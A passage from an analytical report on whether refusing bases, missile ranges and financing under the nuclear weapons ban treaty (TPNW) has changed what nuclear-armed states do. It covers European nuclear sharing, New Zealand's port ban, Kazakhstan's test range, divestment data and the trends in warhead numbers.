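| Germany | Büchel | 10–15 US bombs | Governing coalition committed itself to removal in 2009 and shelved the plan in 2010 |
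| Italy | Aviano and Ghedi | 30–45 US bombs | Parliament voted in 2017 to explore joining the TPNW within NATO obligations |
| Netherlands | Volkel | 10–15 US bombs | Parliament has adopted several motions for removal |
| Türkiye | Incirlik | 20–30 US bombs | No perceptible support for removal |
| United Kingdom | Lakenheath | US bombs possible, unconfirmed | Activists blockaded the base for several hours in April 2025 |
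| Belarus | Probably Asipovichy | Russian warheads claimed, unconfirmed | Exiled opposition objects |

The estimates for the first five hosts add up to between 80 and 120 bombs, and the Monitor puts the total at about 100 to 120. All are B61 gravity bombs, which aircraft drop over the target. They are stored in underground vaults at the hosts' air bases. In a war, the United States would release them to European pilots, who would deliver them.

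The United States is upgrading the Lakenheath air base in Britain to hold nuclear weapons again after about 15 years without them. There are signs that bombs may already have arrived, although the security work is unfinished. The British government also plans to buy 12 nuclear-capable F-35A aircraft for another base, Marham, which is to be equipped for American bombs in the 2030s.

Russia and Belarus announced in late 2023 that they had finished deploying tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and President Alexander Lukashenko later claimed that the country had "dozens". Missiles and aircraft that could deliver them are certainly there, but no public evidence shows where the warheads are or whether they are in the country. Belarus's constitution committed it to remaining free of nuclear weapons until a 2022 referendum, held during a crackdown on civil society, removed that commitment.

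If all five host countries expelled the American bombs, NATO would lose the bases where it keeps them and pilots trained to drop them, though the United States would still have the weapons. How much of this NATO could replace would depend on whether other allies offered bases. In November 2021, while Germany's parties were negotiating a coalition, Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, warned that if Germany opted out, states in eastern Europe could take over its role.

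Several allies have since shown interest in hosting. Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, called in March 2025 for American nuclear weapons on Polish soil and said a month later that French ones would be welcome too. If Poland were a party to the TPNW, the request alone would break the treaty, which also forbids seeking assistance. Lithuania's constitution forbids weapons of mass destruction on its territory, but its defence minister said in March 2025 that the country could revisit that provision if allies proposed realistic plans. Estonia's defence minister said the country was ready to host nuclear-capable aircraft, and in February 2026 its foreign minister would not rule out hosting the weapons themselves. Finnish leaders have also declined to rule out hosting. None of the four countries had received any nuclear weapons by early 2026.

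A new host could not take over at once. In 1997 NATO told Russia that it had no intention of building nuclear storage sites in states that joined the alliance later, though governments can abandon that statement. Construction is also slow. In 2022 American budget documents began to indicate a return to Lakenheath, and the upgrades were still incomplete in early 2026. Replacing a lost base could therefore take four years or more, while the treaty allows only 90 days for removal. Existing hosts might find room sooner.

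By this measure a host has some leverage, mostly political. The hosted bombs make up little more than 1% of the 9,745 warheads available for military use worldwide, yet in 2020 Stoltenberg wrote in a German newspaper to defend the ten or fifteen at Büchel. NATO's leaders plainly care about German participation for reasons unrelated to the number of bombs.

No present host has used that leverage to the full. In 2009 Germany's new coalition agreed to have the bombs removed, and Guido Westerwelle, the foreign minister, promoted the idea enthusiastically. A poll the next year found 85% of Germans in favour. But the United States objected, and the government gave up. Germany had the right to insist on removal, but it treated the matter as a request its ally could decline. Dutch ministers have likewise left the bombs at Volkel despite votes in parliament.

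Opposition to hosting nuclear weapons has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Majorities in Germany and the Netherlands still favour removing the weapons as part of an arms control agreement between the United States and Russia. This is a weak form of opposition because it leaves the decision to the two countries that own most of the world's nuclear weapons.

### New Zealand and the USS Buchanan

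New Zealand refused its ally, the United States, and faced consequences for it. David Lange's Labour Party won the July 1984 election on a promise to make the country nuclear-free, and the new government announced a ban on nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed ships. The United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular warship carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could not find out by asking.

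Washington first cancelled planned visits to avoid provoking Lange, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*, a hostile account from an American think tank. Late in 1984, Washington tested the policy by requesting a visit from the USS Buchanan, an ageing guided-missile destroyer. The ship was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons, and the Americans thought it might escape political attention, according to *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand* on NZHistory, the government's history website.

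Lange's deputy, Geoffrey Palmer, spent a week explaining how the government could reach a decision without challenging American secrecy. Senior figures in the Labour Party then organised a barrage of faxes against the visit. According to the New Zealand Herald, the faxes ended any hope Lange had of reconciling the policy with the alliance. Lange later recalled that "near-uncertainty was not now enough for us." The public would have seen the ship's arrival as a surrender, whatever it had on board. The government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

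Within days the United States cut what NZHistory calls its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand and downgraded political and diplomatic contacts. The word "visible" suggests that some intelligence cooperation continued out of sight. In March the United States withdrew from a joint exercise. Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed that it would no longer maintain its security guarantee under ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, although the treaty stayed in place.

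The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand makes waves for US Navy* (1985) reported a December 1984 poll in which 60% of New Zealanders favoured staying in ANZUS and 22% were against. Many wanted both the alliance and the nuclear-free policy, and Lange argued that they could have both because ANZUS was a conventional alliance, according to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO. Casey-Maslen makes a similar argument about NATO and the ban treaty. The United States, as the stronger ally, rejected Lange's argument, and no legal argument could have prevented it from doing so.

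Measured by unmet share, New Zealand's refusal withheld almost nothing. The country is far from where a nuclear war would be likely to start, and nuclear-armed ships had entered its waters mainly to visit its ports. The US Navy could patrol the Pacific without those visits and could replace a stop in Auckland with one in Australia, so the replacement time was close to zero.

The harsh American response makes more sense as a warning to other allies. Washington worried that more important allies, especially Japan, might copy New Zealand, according to *Cold War abates* in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. If every ally had demanded to know what was on board, the Navy would have had to give up either its secrecy or many of its ports. Even a small refusal can seriously threaten a stronger state's interests if others are likely to copy it, which gives that state a reason to punish it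 heavily.

New Zealand held out, and in 1987 its parliament put the policy into law, in the Act whose criminal penalties also cover aid to foreign weapons programmes. Warships carrying nuclear weapons may not enter internal waters, and aircraft carrying them may not land. Ships keep the right of innocent passage through the territorial sea. Because the United States keeps secret which of its ships are carrying nuclear weapons, the government makes its own judgement without having to ask the visitor. It uses public and other information about which classes of vessel carry such weapons, and an advisory committee helps the prime minister. American, British, French and Indian warships have all visited under this system.

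The United States eventually accepted the arrangement. Declarations in 2010 and 2012 affirmed military cooperation with New Zealand, most of which has been restored, and conventionally armed American warships have returned. New Zealand did not have to repeal its law, but it took 25 years to reach the first declaration.

American surface ships no longer carry nuclear weapons, but the evidence does not support crediting New Zealand with the change. President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, and the collapse of the main adversary explains the order far better than a port ban six years earlier. Even Aotearoa Lawyers for Peace and Parliamentarians for Nuclear Nonproliferation and Disarmament, which had every reason to credit New Zealand, do not. The secrecy that caused the quarrel has also survived. When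 reports appeared that nuclear weapons were returning to Lakenheath, Britain's defence ministry still called it longstanding British and NATO policy to neither confirm nor deny where nuclear weapons are.

### Kazakhstan and the range at Sary-Shagan

Kazakhstan leases Russia the Sary-Shagan range, which the Soviet Union established in 1956. Russia has intermittently used it as an impact area for intercontinental missile tests. *Russian ICBM Test Raises Questions for Kazakhstan* (Rosa Hernández, 2023) reports that a Russian training warhead hit its target there on 11 April 2023. Russia fired another missile into the range in April 2024. Kazakhstan was a party to the TPNW at the time of both tests.

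The missiles Russia tests in Kazakhstan carry training warheads, which are not nuclear weapons, so the ban on stationing does not apply. The dispute is over the ban on assistance. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Kazakhstan* found that the tests help Russia to develop and possess nuclear weapons, which made the country non-compliant for 2024. It recommended that Kazakhstan ask Russia to stop testing nuclear-capable missiles there. The Monitor had reached the same finding in 2019, before the treaty was in force. Kazakhstan maintains that the tests are not a breach.

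Kazakhstan's position is hard to defend. Russia announced the 2023 test, so Kazakhstan knew what the range was for. A nuclear missile force needs flight tests, and these need somewhere for the warhead to land. Under the legal test of significant contribution, it would not matter that Russia could test its missiles elsewhere.

Kazakhstan has stopped Russian tests before. In March 2014 a Russian meteorological rocket exploded near a village in the west of the country, and the next day the defence ministry suspended rocket and missile tests at all the military sites Russia rented in Kazakhstan, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan halts Russian missile tests on its land after rocket crash* (2014). The government was therefore able to refuse, at least temporarily and for safety reasons. Safety might again be an easier reason to give than the treaty. Local people quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Missiles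 made in Russia, tested in Kazakhstan and fired on Ukraine* complain that cattle drink from missile craters, and they suspect that the tests cause cancer. Their suspicions are unproven, but a government could cite them as grounds for an inquiry without accusing Russia of any nuclear activity.

The Arms Control Association's *An Early Test for the TPNW* urged Kazakhstan to seek changes to the 2015 agreement that governs the lease. It also acknowledged that Kazakhstan borders Russia, a nuclear-armed state that dominates Belarus and has invaded Ukraine. Kazakhstan may reasonably fear a worse response than New Zealand received. In March 2025 it presided over the third meeting of the treaty's parties, less than a year after the missile test that had put its compliance in doubt.

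The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor identified no Russian test into Sary-Shagan in 2025 and recorded Kazakhstan as compliant for that year. One year without a test shows little, because Russia has always used the range irregularly. The absence could reflect a private Kazakh request, a gap in the Russian test schedule or a decision to test elsewhere.

Russia may soon need the range less. It has been building a test base at Severo-Yeniseysky, in Siberia, that could replace Sary-Shagan. The main construction may have been complete by the end of 2024, though Russia does not appear to have used the base yet. If Kazakhstan had refused use of the range before the work began, Russia would have lost this capacity until it built a substitute, except for what its existing Kura range on the Kamchatka peninsula could absorb. Once the new base is working, a refusal may cause no gap at all. Kazakhstan could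 then keep its treaty promise with little disruption to Russia, and perhaps with less risk to itself, but it would have lost whatever bargaining power the range once gave it.

### The Marshall Islands and Kwajalein

The Marshall Islands leases land at Kwajalein Atoll to the United States for a test site where long-range missiles land. The United States launched unarmed intercontinental missiles towards it in February, May and November 2025. The November missile, a Minuteman III, flew 6,760 kilometres from California.

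The Marshall Islands has not joined the TPNW, so allowing the tests does not breach the treaty. If it joined, it would have to stop them but could keep the range open, because what conflicts with the treaty is using the site to maintain and develop nuclear missiles. The site's official name describes it as a missile defence test site, and that work could in principle continue under the same lease.

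A refusal here would withhold something more useful to a nuclear power than New Zealand's harbours were. The United States would have to find another site with instruments to record how its warheads arrive, or aim at open ocean and perhaps learn less from each test. Equipping a new site could take years. Existing warheads and missiles would stay in service meanwhile, so the immediate effects would be less confidence in their performance and a slower start for new designs.

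The Marshall Islands, which the United States used as a nuclear testing ground, has long supported disarmament. It has more leverage over a nuclear arsenal than most of the treaty's members, but also much more to lose by using it, because the United States pays for a missile test range there. It could reduce that risk by refusing only tests of nuclear-capable missiles, since the United States would still have a reason to keep the range and go on paying for it.

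## Refusing money: financing and divestment

A state with no bases or missile ranges to close may still have money to withhold. Governments own pension funds and regulate banks, and many companies that build nuclear weapons raise money from private investors. Divestment, which means selling a company's shares and refusing to buy more, is easy to carry out but also easy to get around, because someone else buys every share that a divesting investor sells.

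### What the treaty says about money

The TPNW does not mention financing, but South Africa thought the ban on assistance already covered it. The ICRC cites Austria, Mexico, Mozambique and New Zealand as taking a similar view of financing, transit or both. Cuba explicitly declared when it joined that the assistance clause prohibits financing any activity the treaty forbids. That declaration does not bind other parties.

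The ICRC agrees that financing can count as assistance, but only if it passes the same two tests as any other help. The knowledge test is usually easy to meet because the largest producers' nuclear contracts are public. The second test, whether the money contributes significantly to a weapon, is harder to apply.

According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an ordinary purchase of shares in a nuclear weapons company does not break the treaty, but a significant stake does, especially a controlling one. The Monitor sets no percentage threshold, because influence depends on who owns the rest of the company and on national law. A 10% stake may be decisive if thousands of small investors hold the other shares, but it gives very little influence if someone else owns a majority. A loan or credit line earmarked for nuclear weapons work is also unlawful. These limits apply to private banks and individuals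 as well as to governments.

A general-purpose loan falls between these cases. If a bank lends a missile maker $1 billion without specifying its use, the company can spend the money on nuclear missiles, or spend it on airliners and put the cash this frees into missiles. *At Great Cost* (Muñoz, Snyder and Oudes, 2025) points out that even earmarked funds tend to free other money in this way. If so, the distinction between earmarked and general lending makes little economic sense, and banning only earmarked loans would have little effect. A party that wants its refusal to have some effect should forbid general loans to these companies in its own law. The Convention on Cluster Munitions is a precedent of sorts. It does not mention financing either, but its ban on assistance is widely thought to cover it.

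### Who finances the producers

*At Great Cost* is the February 2025 edition of Don't Bank on the Bomb, a series of surveys by ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX. It covered 24 companies heavily involved in making or maintaining nuclear weapons. It counted any financial institution that had taken part since January 2022 in lending to these companies or in underwriting (arranging the sale of new shares or bonds). It also counted any that owned at least 0.5% of a company's shares or bonds. The survey left out government financing. Its totals greatly exceed what investors put into nuclear weapons because it did not try to separate nuclear work from a company's other business.

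The survey found 260 institutions, down from 287 in the previous edition and 338 in 2021. NTI's *Risky Business* cited the latest fall as a sign that change was possible. The number rose again in the next edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), which counted 301 institutions financing 25 companies.

| Survey year | Institutions | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting |
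|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 338 | $354 billion | $331 billion |
| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

The value of shares and bonds rose throughout, even while the number of institutions was falling. This is less of a setback for the campaign than it seems, because shares make up 98% of the 2025 figure, and a rise in the share price makes a holding worth more without giving the company any new money. The survey does not show how much of the $195 billion increase in the last year came from higher prices, but it was probably a large part, since defence shares have done well.

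Loans and underwriting are a better measure, because they bring companies new cash. They fell by almost a fifth between 2021 and 2024. This is the best evidence in the surveys that refusal was having an effect, but it is not strong, since companies also borrow less when they need less money. In 2025 loans and underwriting rose by 11%. Each edition covers nearly three years of deals and overlaps with the one before, so a single year's change deserves some caution. Changes to the list of companies may also explain some of the new financiers.

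Hardly any of this money comes from members of the treaty. Only three of the 301 institutions are based in a member state, all in South Africa. According to Muñoz and Snyder's lists, these three hold or have lent about $185 million between them, less than 0.02% of the total. Even if every party to the TPNW banned all such financing and enforced the ban perfectly, the producers could easily replace the money. The ten largest investors, eight of them American, hold two-thirds of the shares and bonds. Treaty members can therefore affect the producers' funding only if investors in nuclear-armed and umbrella states copy them.

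### The European Union and Norway change their rules

Many European investors excluded nuclear weapons, often as "controversial weapons". EU sustainable finance rules used the same term, and the European Commission came to accept that the definition caused confusion, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU sustainable finance and environmental elements of the Defence Readiness Omnibus*. The Commission proposed to replace the term with "prohibited weapons", limited to anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. The European Parliament approved the change in November 2025, according to the campaign group ICBUW's *"Sustainable" Investments Financing Depleted Uranium Weapons in Ukraine* (2026).

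On 30 December the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) explained how the rules apply to defence companies. According to Muñoz and Snyder, the notice expressly excludes nuclear weapons from the new definition and adds that the EU defence industry "enhances sustainability". Twelve European financial institutions had asked for a wider definition earlier in the year.

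Under the new rules, a fund may still exclude nuclear weapons, but its managers can no longer tell clients that the EU's own definition might require the exclusion.

Some investors had already loosened their restrictions on nuclear weapons companies. In March 2025 the German insurer Allianz said it would allow them into its environmental, social and governance (ESG) funds. The Swedish bank SEB now accepts such companies if they have their headquarters in a NATO country. PFA, a Danish pension fund that used to exclude nuclear weapons altogether, relaxed its policy so it could buy a wider range of defence shares. Others have kept their restrictions. In a survey of fund managers by the investment bank Jefferies, 38% still prohibited stakes in nuclear weapons manufacturers and 34% allowed investment in nuclear weaponry, according to Bloomberg's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'*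 (2026).

The most important case is Norway's Government Pension Fund Global (the Oil Fund). It is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, with about $2.1 trillion, and other investors have used its ethical guidelines as a model. Norway has not joined the TPNW, so the fund's refusal to invest in producers of nuclear weapons has always been a national policy. In 2024 Norway's central bank, which runs the fund, excluded General Dynamics and the Indian company Larsen & Toubro for making key components of nuclear weapons (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Decisions on exclusion*). The guidelines bar the fund from investing in 14 defence companies with a combined value of about $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* (2026).

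The fund's refusal was never complete. Muñoz and Snyder found that it held $6.1 billion in the companies they surveyed, up from $2.7 billion in the previous edition of the survey. *Argumentasjonsnotat Oljefondet* (2025), a Norwegian paper calling for stricter rules, lists RTX, Leonardo and Rolls-Royce among the fund's holdings.

In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the guidelines pending a review. The fund's Council on Ethics still passes information about companies to the central bank but no longer advises on exclusion, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The review committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed keeping the ban on nuclear weapons producers but exempting those based in allied states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers, according to the Norwegian School of Economics' *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). This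 would let American, British and French companies return but keep Chinese and Indian ones out. ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers* quotes Svein Gjedrem, the committee's chair, as saying it was "ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the NPT.

Jens Stoltenberg, the former NATO secretary-general who defended the bombs at Büchel and is now Norway's finance minister, had asked for the review. He called it a paradox that Norway belongs to NATO while its fund can't invest in the companies that make NATO's nuclear deterrent credible. ICAN (2026) replied in a submission to the committee that doing business with a company does not oblige a state to profit from it as well. Stoltenberg is right that the policy is inconsistent, but Norway could also fix that by giving up its reliance on nuclear weapons, as the TPNW's supporters want.

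The exclusions remain in place for now. Labour governs without a majority and needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget. Both parties oppose the change, as do some in Labour, including the leader of its youth wing (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). Only the right-wing Progress Party was clearly in favour. Parliament is due to vote in June 2027.

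SEB and the Norwegian committee have arrived at much the same rule, which allows investment in an ally's nuclear weapons but not in an adversary's. The TPNW's supporters have spent a decade arguing that these weapons are unacceptable whoever owns them. An investor who adopts the new rule will still exclude some companies, but this will put no pressure on the investor's own country or its allies.

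### What divestment costs a company

If *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) is right, the exclusions would have cost the companies very little even if they had held and spread. The paper, by finance professors at Stanford and the Wharton School, models the trading of existing shares.

When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the remaining investors must hold more of them, which they will do only at a lower price. A lower price means a higher return on the same expected profits, and the company must now offer that higher return, called its cost of capital, to anyone who puts in new money. Projects that would just have paid for themselves at the old rate no longer do, so the company invests less and grows more slowly.

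The size of the effect depends on how much persuading the remaining investors need. Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides with the same title, approximate it as

extra cost of capital ≈ *MRP* × *V* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²).

Here *MRP* is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, which has historically been about 6% a year. *V* is the excluded companies' share of the stock market's total value, and *γ* is the fraction of wealth held by investors who refuse to own them. *ρ* is the correlation between the returns on excluded shares and the returns on all other shares. The result is the extra return that excluded companies must offer compared with the rest of the market.

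The fraction *γ*/(1 − *γ*) measures how much more of the excluded shares the willing investors have to hold. If investors with 10% of wealth refuse, the others must absorb their portion, which increases each willing investor's holding by a ninth. If investors with half of wealth refuse, the holding doubles, and if those with 90% refuse, it grows tenfold. The correlation matters because investors dislike being heavily exposed to one kind of risk. When excluded shares rise and fall almost exactly with the others, an investor can hold more of them and less of something else with little change in overall risk.

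Berk and van Binsbergen applied this to American shares that a well-known ethical index leaves out. These shares made up 27% of the market, and the correlation between their returns and those of the rest of the market was 0.93. With about 2% of investors' money in ethical funds, the excluded companies' cost of capital would be 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher. With 33%, the highest estimate they found for ethical investors' share of the money, the increase would rise to 10.6 basis points. They conclude that ethical investors would have to make up more than 80% of the market to change what companies do.

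The same formula gives a rough idea of what Norway's exclusion costs the 14 companies. Assume that the world's stock markets are worth $100 trillion, which is on the low side and so exaggerates the effect. The excluded companies, at $1 trillion, are then 1% of the market, and the fund is about 2% of investors' wealth. Assume also that the correlation is only 0.6, since defence shares may respond to wars that hurt other companies. This too makes divestment look more powerful. The calculation is

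6% × 0.01 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.0008%,

or about 0.08 basis points. On $1 trillion of shares, the companies' owners would require roughly $8 million a year more in returns, shared among all 14 companies.

The figure would be about $43 million a year if 10% of the world's investors joined Norway, and $384 million if half did. The larger amount is less than 0.4% of the $100 billion that the nuclear-armed states spent on their arsenals in 2024, and some of it would fall on conventional weapons and civilian products. The formula assumes that the excluded shares are about as volatile as the market. If they were 50% more volatile, each result would be 2.25 times as large, which would not change the conclusion.

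Real share prices seem to support the model. Berk and van Binsbergen examined share prices when companies joined or left the ethical index between 2002 and 2021. Prices rose by 0.24% when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance. This evidence is limited because the index did not single out nuclear weapons, and some economists have found much larger effects on the cost of capital for polluting companies. Economists also disagree about how readily other investors replace those who divest. But the estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor for Norway's refusal to matter to a missile programme's budget.

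Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to buy shares, or even a majority stake, instead of divesting, and to use their votes to change the company. A party to the TPNW could not safely take this advice. Under the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's interpretation, a shareholding large enough to influence a nuclear weapons company would breach the treaty, and the Monitor makes no exception for an owner who intends to close the production line.

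### Why government contracts weaken the effect

The model assumes that a company drops projects when their returns no longer justify the cost of capital. This is reasonable for a carmaker deciding whether to build another factory, but a nuclear missile has only one customer, a government that wants it for non-financial reasons and can raise taxes to pay for it. If the manufacturer's capital becomes more expensive, the manufacturer can ask for a higher price in the next contract, and the government will probably pay.

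The contracts also make it easier for the companies to raise money. Muñoz and Snyder put the potential value of outstanding nuclear weapons contracts at $75 billion or more for Honeywell, $28 billion for General Dynamics and $16 billion for Northrop Grumman. A bank has little reason to worry about a borrower with that much work on order from the United States government. If private lenders did refuse, the government could pay in advance, lend the money itself or take over the factory.

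Some governments have never needed private lenders for their nuclear weapons. Muñoz and Snyder could trace companies and their financiers for only five of the nine arsenals: those of China, France, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia, either the state owns or controls the producers and the survey found no outside financing, or too little information is public. Divestment therefore puts the most pressure on democracies with open capital markets, though even there the pressure is light. A project that depended on new private capital would be more vulnerable, and frontier AI companies, some of which have sovereign funds among their investors, are closer to that position.

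Even a company's complete withdrawal may leave a weapons programme unharmed. Jacobs, an American engineering firm, had been on the Council on Ethics' *Nuclear Weapons* list since 2012. In September 2024 it spun off several businesses, including the one that helped to run the Nevada National Security Site, part of the American nuclear weapons complex. That business is now part of another company, Amentum, which has replaced Jacobs on the campaigners' list of producers, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Producing mass destruction*. The site lost nothing in the change, yet investors who had avoided Jacobs over its nuclear weapons work can now buy its shares without that objection.

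### Stigma and company policy

Campaigners rest their case on public embarrassment rather than the cost of capital. When a large fund excludes a company, it publishes the company's name and the reason. Smaller investors without research departments copy the decision, and journalists and job applicants notice it. A company that earns only a little from nuclear weapons may then decide that the work isn't worth the embarrassment. This might happen even if the share price had not moved, so Berk and van Binsbergen's calculations do not refute the argument.

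ICAN told the Norwegian committee that the fund's ethical policies had helped to close production lines for inhumane weapons, and that other investors cite its guidelines in drafting their own. There are also signs that exclusion affects individual companies. According to the Council on Ethics' list, Norway lifted its exclusions of AECOM in 2020 and Serco in 2023, which suggests that both had given up the nuclear work for which they were excluded. Engineering and service companies like these have many other clients. The embarrassment of exclusion matters little to a company such as Northrop Grumman, which builds nuclear missiles under some of its biggest contracts.

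Stigma would weaken a weapons programme only if it drove companies out faster than others replaced them. Nothing in the surveys shows this happening. All the arsenals they cover are still being modernised, and Amentum was ready to replace Jacobs when it left.

Stigma among investors has also proved easier to reverse than its supporters hoped. By early 2025, according to Muñoz and colleagues, 131 investors had publicly backed the TPNW, and the number financing nuclear weapons had fallen in every edition of their report since the treaty entered into force. Then governments began telling banks and pension funds that investing in defence was responsible, and within about a year several of these institutions had rewritten their policies. Neither the treaty nor the effects of a nuclear explosion had changed, so these investors had apparently been guided more by their governments' view of nuclear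 weapons than by the treaty. Because their governments reject the treaty, it gave them little reason to resist.

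## Judging whether refusal has changed what nuclear powers do

Persuading a bank or pension fund to sell its shares, like a government's refusal to provide money, territory or parts, is meant to get the nuclear powers to cut their arsenals, bring weapons home or give up a planned missile. None of the nine has yet taken any such step that can be traced to the TPNW. It is hard to say how much this proves, because the treaty has been in force for less than six years, and there has been a major war in Europe for most of that time.

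### What would count as success

If refusing help ever leads a nuclear power to cut its arsenal, the cut should come after a supplier has withdrawn, the weapons programme has faced higher costs or delays, and the government has begun to doubt that the weapon is worth the trouble. Anyone who credits the treaty with a cut in warheads should therefore be able to point to an earlier cancelled contract, delay or budget fight. The effects of stigma are harder to detect, but they should still appear somewhere, at least in the reasons officials give for their decisions.

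The effect of a refusal is the difference between what a nuclear power did and what it would have done without the refusal. Nobody can observe the latter, so the order of events is a poor guide. The United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships some years after New Zealand's port ban, but that doesn't show that the ban caused the removal.

BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026), a think-tank brief, treats helping victims of nuclear weapons and cleaning up contaminated land as a key test of the treaty's progress. This is a reasonable standard for a humanitarian treaty, but members can go a long way towards meeting it without any nuclear power's cooperation, so meeting it would give them no leverage over nuclear powers' arsenals.

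### The arsenals since 2017

The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, 144 fewer than a year earlier. That total includes retired warheads waiting to be taken apart, and the decline no longer looks like slow disarmament when these are counted separately from the warheads that armed forces could use.

| Warheads | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Change |
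|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,331 | 12,187 | −144 |
| Available for military use | 9,604 | 9,745 | +141 |
| Retired (total minus available) | 2,727 | 2,442 | −285 |
| Deployed (part of those available) | 3,904 | 4,012 | +108 |

The total fell only because Russia and the United States dismantled some of their retired warheads. The number available for use has risen every year since 2017, when it reached a low of 9,272, and is now 473 (5%) higher. The latest annual rise was 141 warheads, compared with an average of about 53 over the nine years.

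Nuclear arsenals are likely to grow further. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded theirs in 2025, and France announced in March 2026 that it would add warheads for the first time in decades. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. According to allAfrica, the General Assembly's president told the Review Conference that this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. The Monitor's discouraging figures are hard to dismiss as the work of an opponent, because Austria, one of the ban's leading sponsors, pays for it.

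The number of usable warheads began to increase after the year the UN conference adopted the treaty. Timing alone doesn't show that the treaty caused this increase, nor would it show that the treaty caused a later fall. Arsenals might have grown even faster without the ban, but then there should be some sign of a nuclear power holding back, and the Monitor finds that no disarmament initiative is under consideration.

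The Monitor also found that no state tested a nuclear explosive in 2025 or made a threat of nuclear use that would breach the treaty. The TPNW deserves little credit for the absence of tests, because only North Korea has carried out a nuclear test explosion this century and most of the other nuclear powers stopped in the 1990s.

### Who joins and who helps

A simple comparison between members and outsiders favors the treaty. In 2025, none of its 99 parties and signatories broke any of its prohibitions, while 43 of the 98 other states (44%) acted in conflict with at least one, including 38 that assisted or encouraged nuclear armament.

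States choose whether to join the treaty, and those with nothing to give up are the easiest to recruit, so members' compliance does not by itself show that the treaty changed their conduct. Finding its effect would require comparing how each state behaves as a member with how it would have behaved outside the treaty. For most members the difference is probably close to zero, since 53 states that had not joined by the end of 2025 kept all the rules anyway.

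Kazakhstan is a better test because it had a missile range to withhold. The result is not encouraging, since Russian tests continued there after Kazakhstan joined the treaty. One case can't settle whether refusal changes what nuclear powers do, but hardly any other members have something similar to withhold.

Sceptics also have reason to be careful with this evidence. The treaty's members have achieved little by refusing because they had little to withhold, so their record cannot show what would happen if Germany or Italy joined. Either country would have to withdraw a base, trained pilots and industrial support, which is more than any member has had to give up.

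Such states are moving in the other direction. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many umbrella states have taken on more nuclear tasks, including larger roles in strike exercises, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Finland and Sweden sent observers to the treaty's first meeting that year, as Arms Control Today's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reported, but both have since joined NATO and become umbrella states. *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (川崎, 2026), a Japanese campaigner's newsletter, reports that some people in Japan expect the United States to deploy a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia and want to reconsider Japan's long-standing policy of keeping nuclear weapons out.

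### What the nuclear powers' opposition proves

One argument for the treaty's importance is that nuclear powers would hardly bother to oppose something harmless. The best evidence is a paper the United States circulated to NATO in 2016, in which it described the damage it feared from a ban if allies joined, including the loss of deterrence's legitimacy. No NATO ally has joined, though, so the paper isn't evidence that the ban has done any damage. It may even help to explain why the allies stayed out.

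Five of the nuclear powers have joined the NPT, but they resist disarmament commitments under that treaty too. At its review conference in May 2026, the five worked together to strip specific disarmament steps from the draft outcome, though they agreed on little else, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Their hostility to the ban may therefore reflect a general dislike of disarmament commitments, which makes it weak evidence that the ban in particular worries them.

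Flatoff and Kimball report that several states at that conference criticised the stationing of American weapons in Europe, and that allied governments in western Europe worked hard to argue that nuclear sharing complies with the letter of the NPT. Supporters of the ban can take a little encouragement from this, since governments seldom defend a practice that nobody questions, but the allies did not offer to reduce nuclear sharing.

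The news agency IPS found that NPT members seldom acknowledged the ban treaty in their speeches at the conference. The fourth revision of the draft still referred to the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but the conference ended without adopting the draft.

Companies have yielded to pressure more readily than governments. A few apparently dropped their nuclear work after Norway's fund excluded them, but other contractors can take it over.

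On 1 December 2026, during the treaty's Review Conference in New York, France's National Assembly passed a major reform of the Loi Morin, the law under which France compensates people harmed by its nuclear tests. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, a blog post on the meeting (Perera, 2026), lists the vote among the week's breakthroughs in nuclear justice. But the law dates from 2010, seven years before the treaty, and the fact that the vote took place during the conference doesn't show that either influenced the other.

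### Will stigma work slowly?

The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor expects the ban treaty's influence to build gradually because such treaties need time to gain acceptance and authority. It notes that the ban treaty's membership has grown at roughly the same pace as that of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention. The NPT's history gives this view some support, since China and France stayed out for more than 20 years before joining in 1992.

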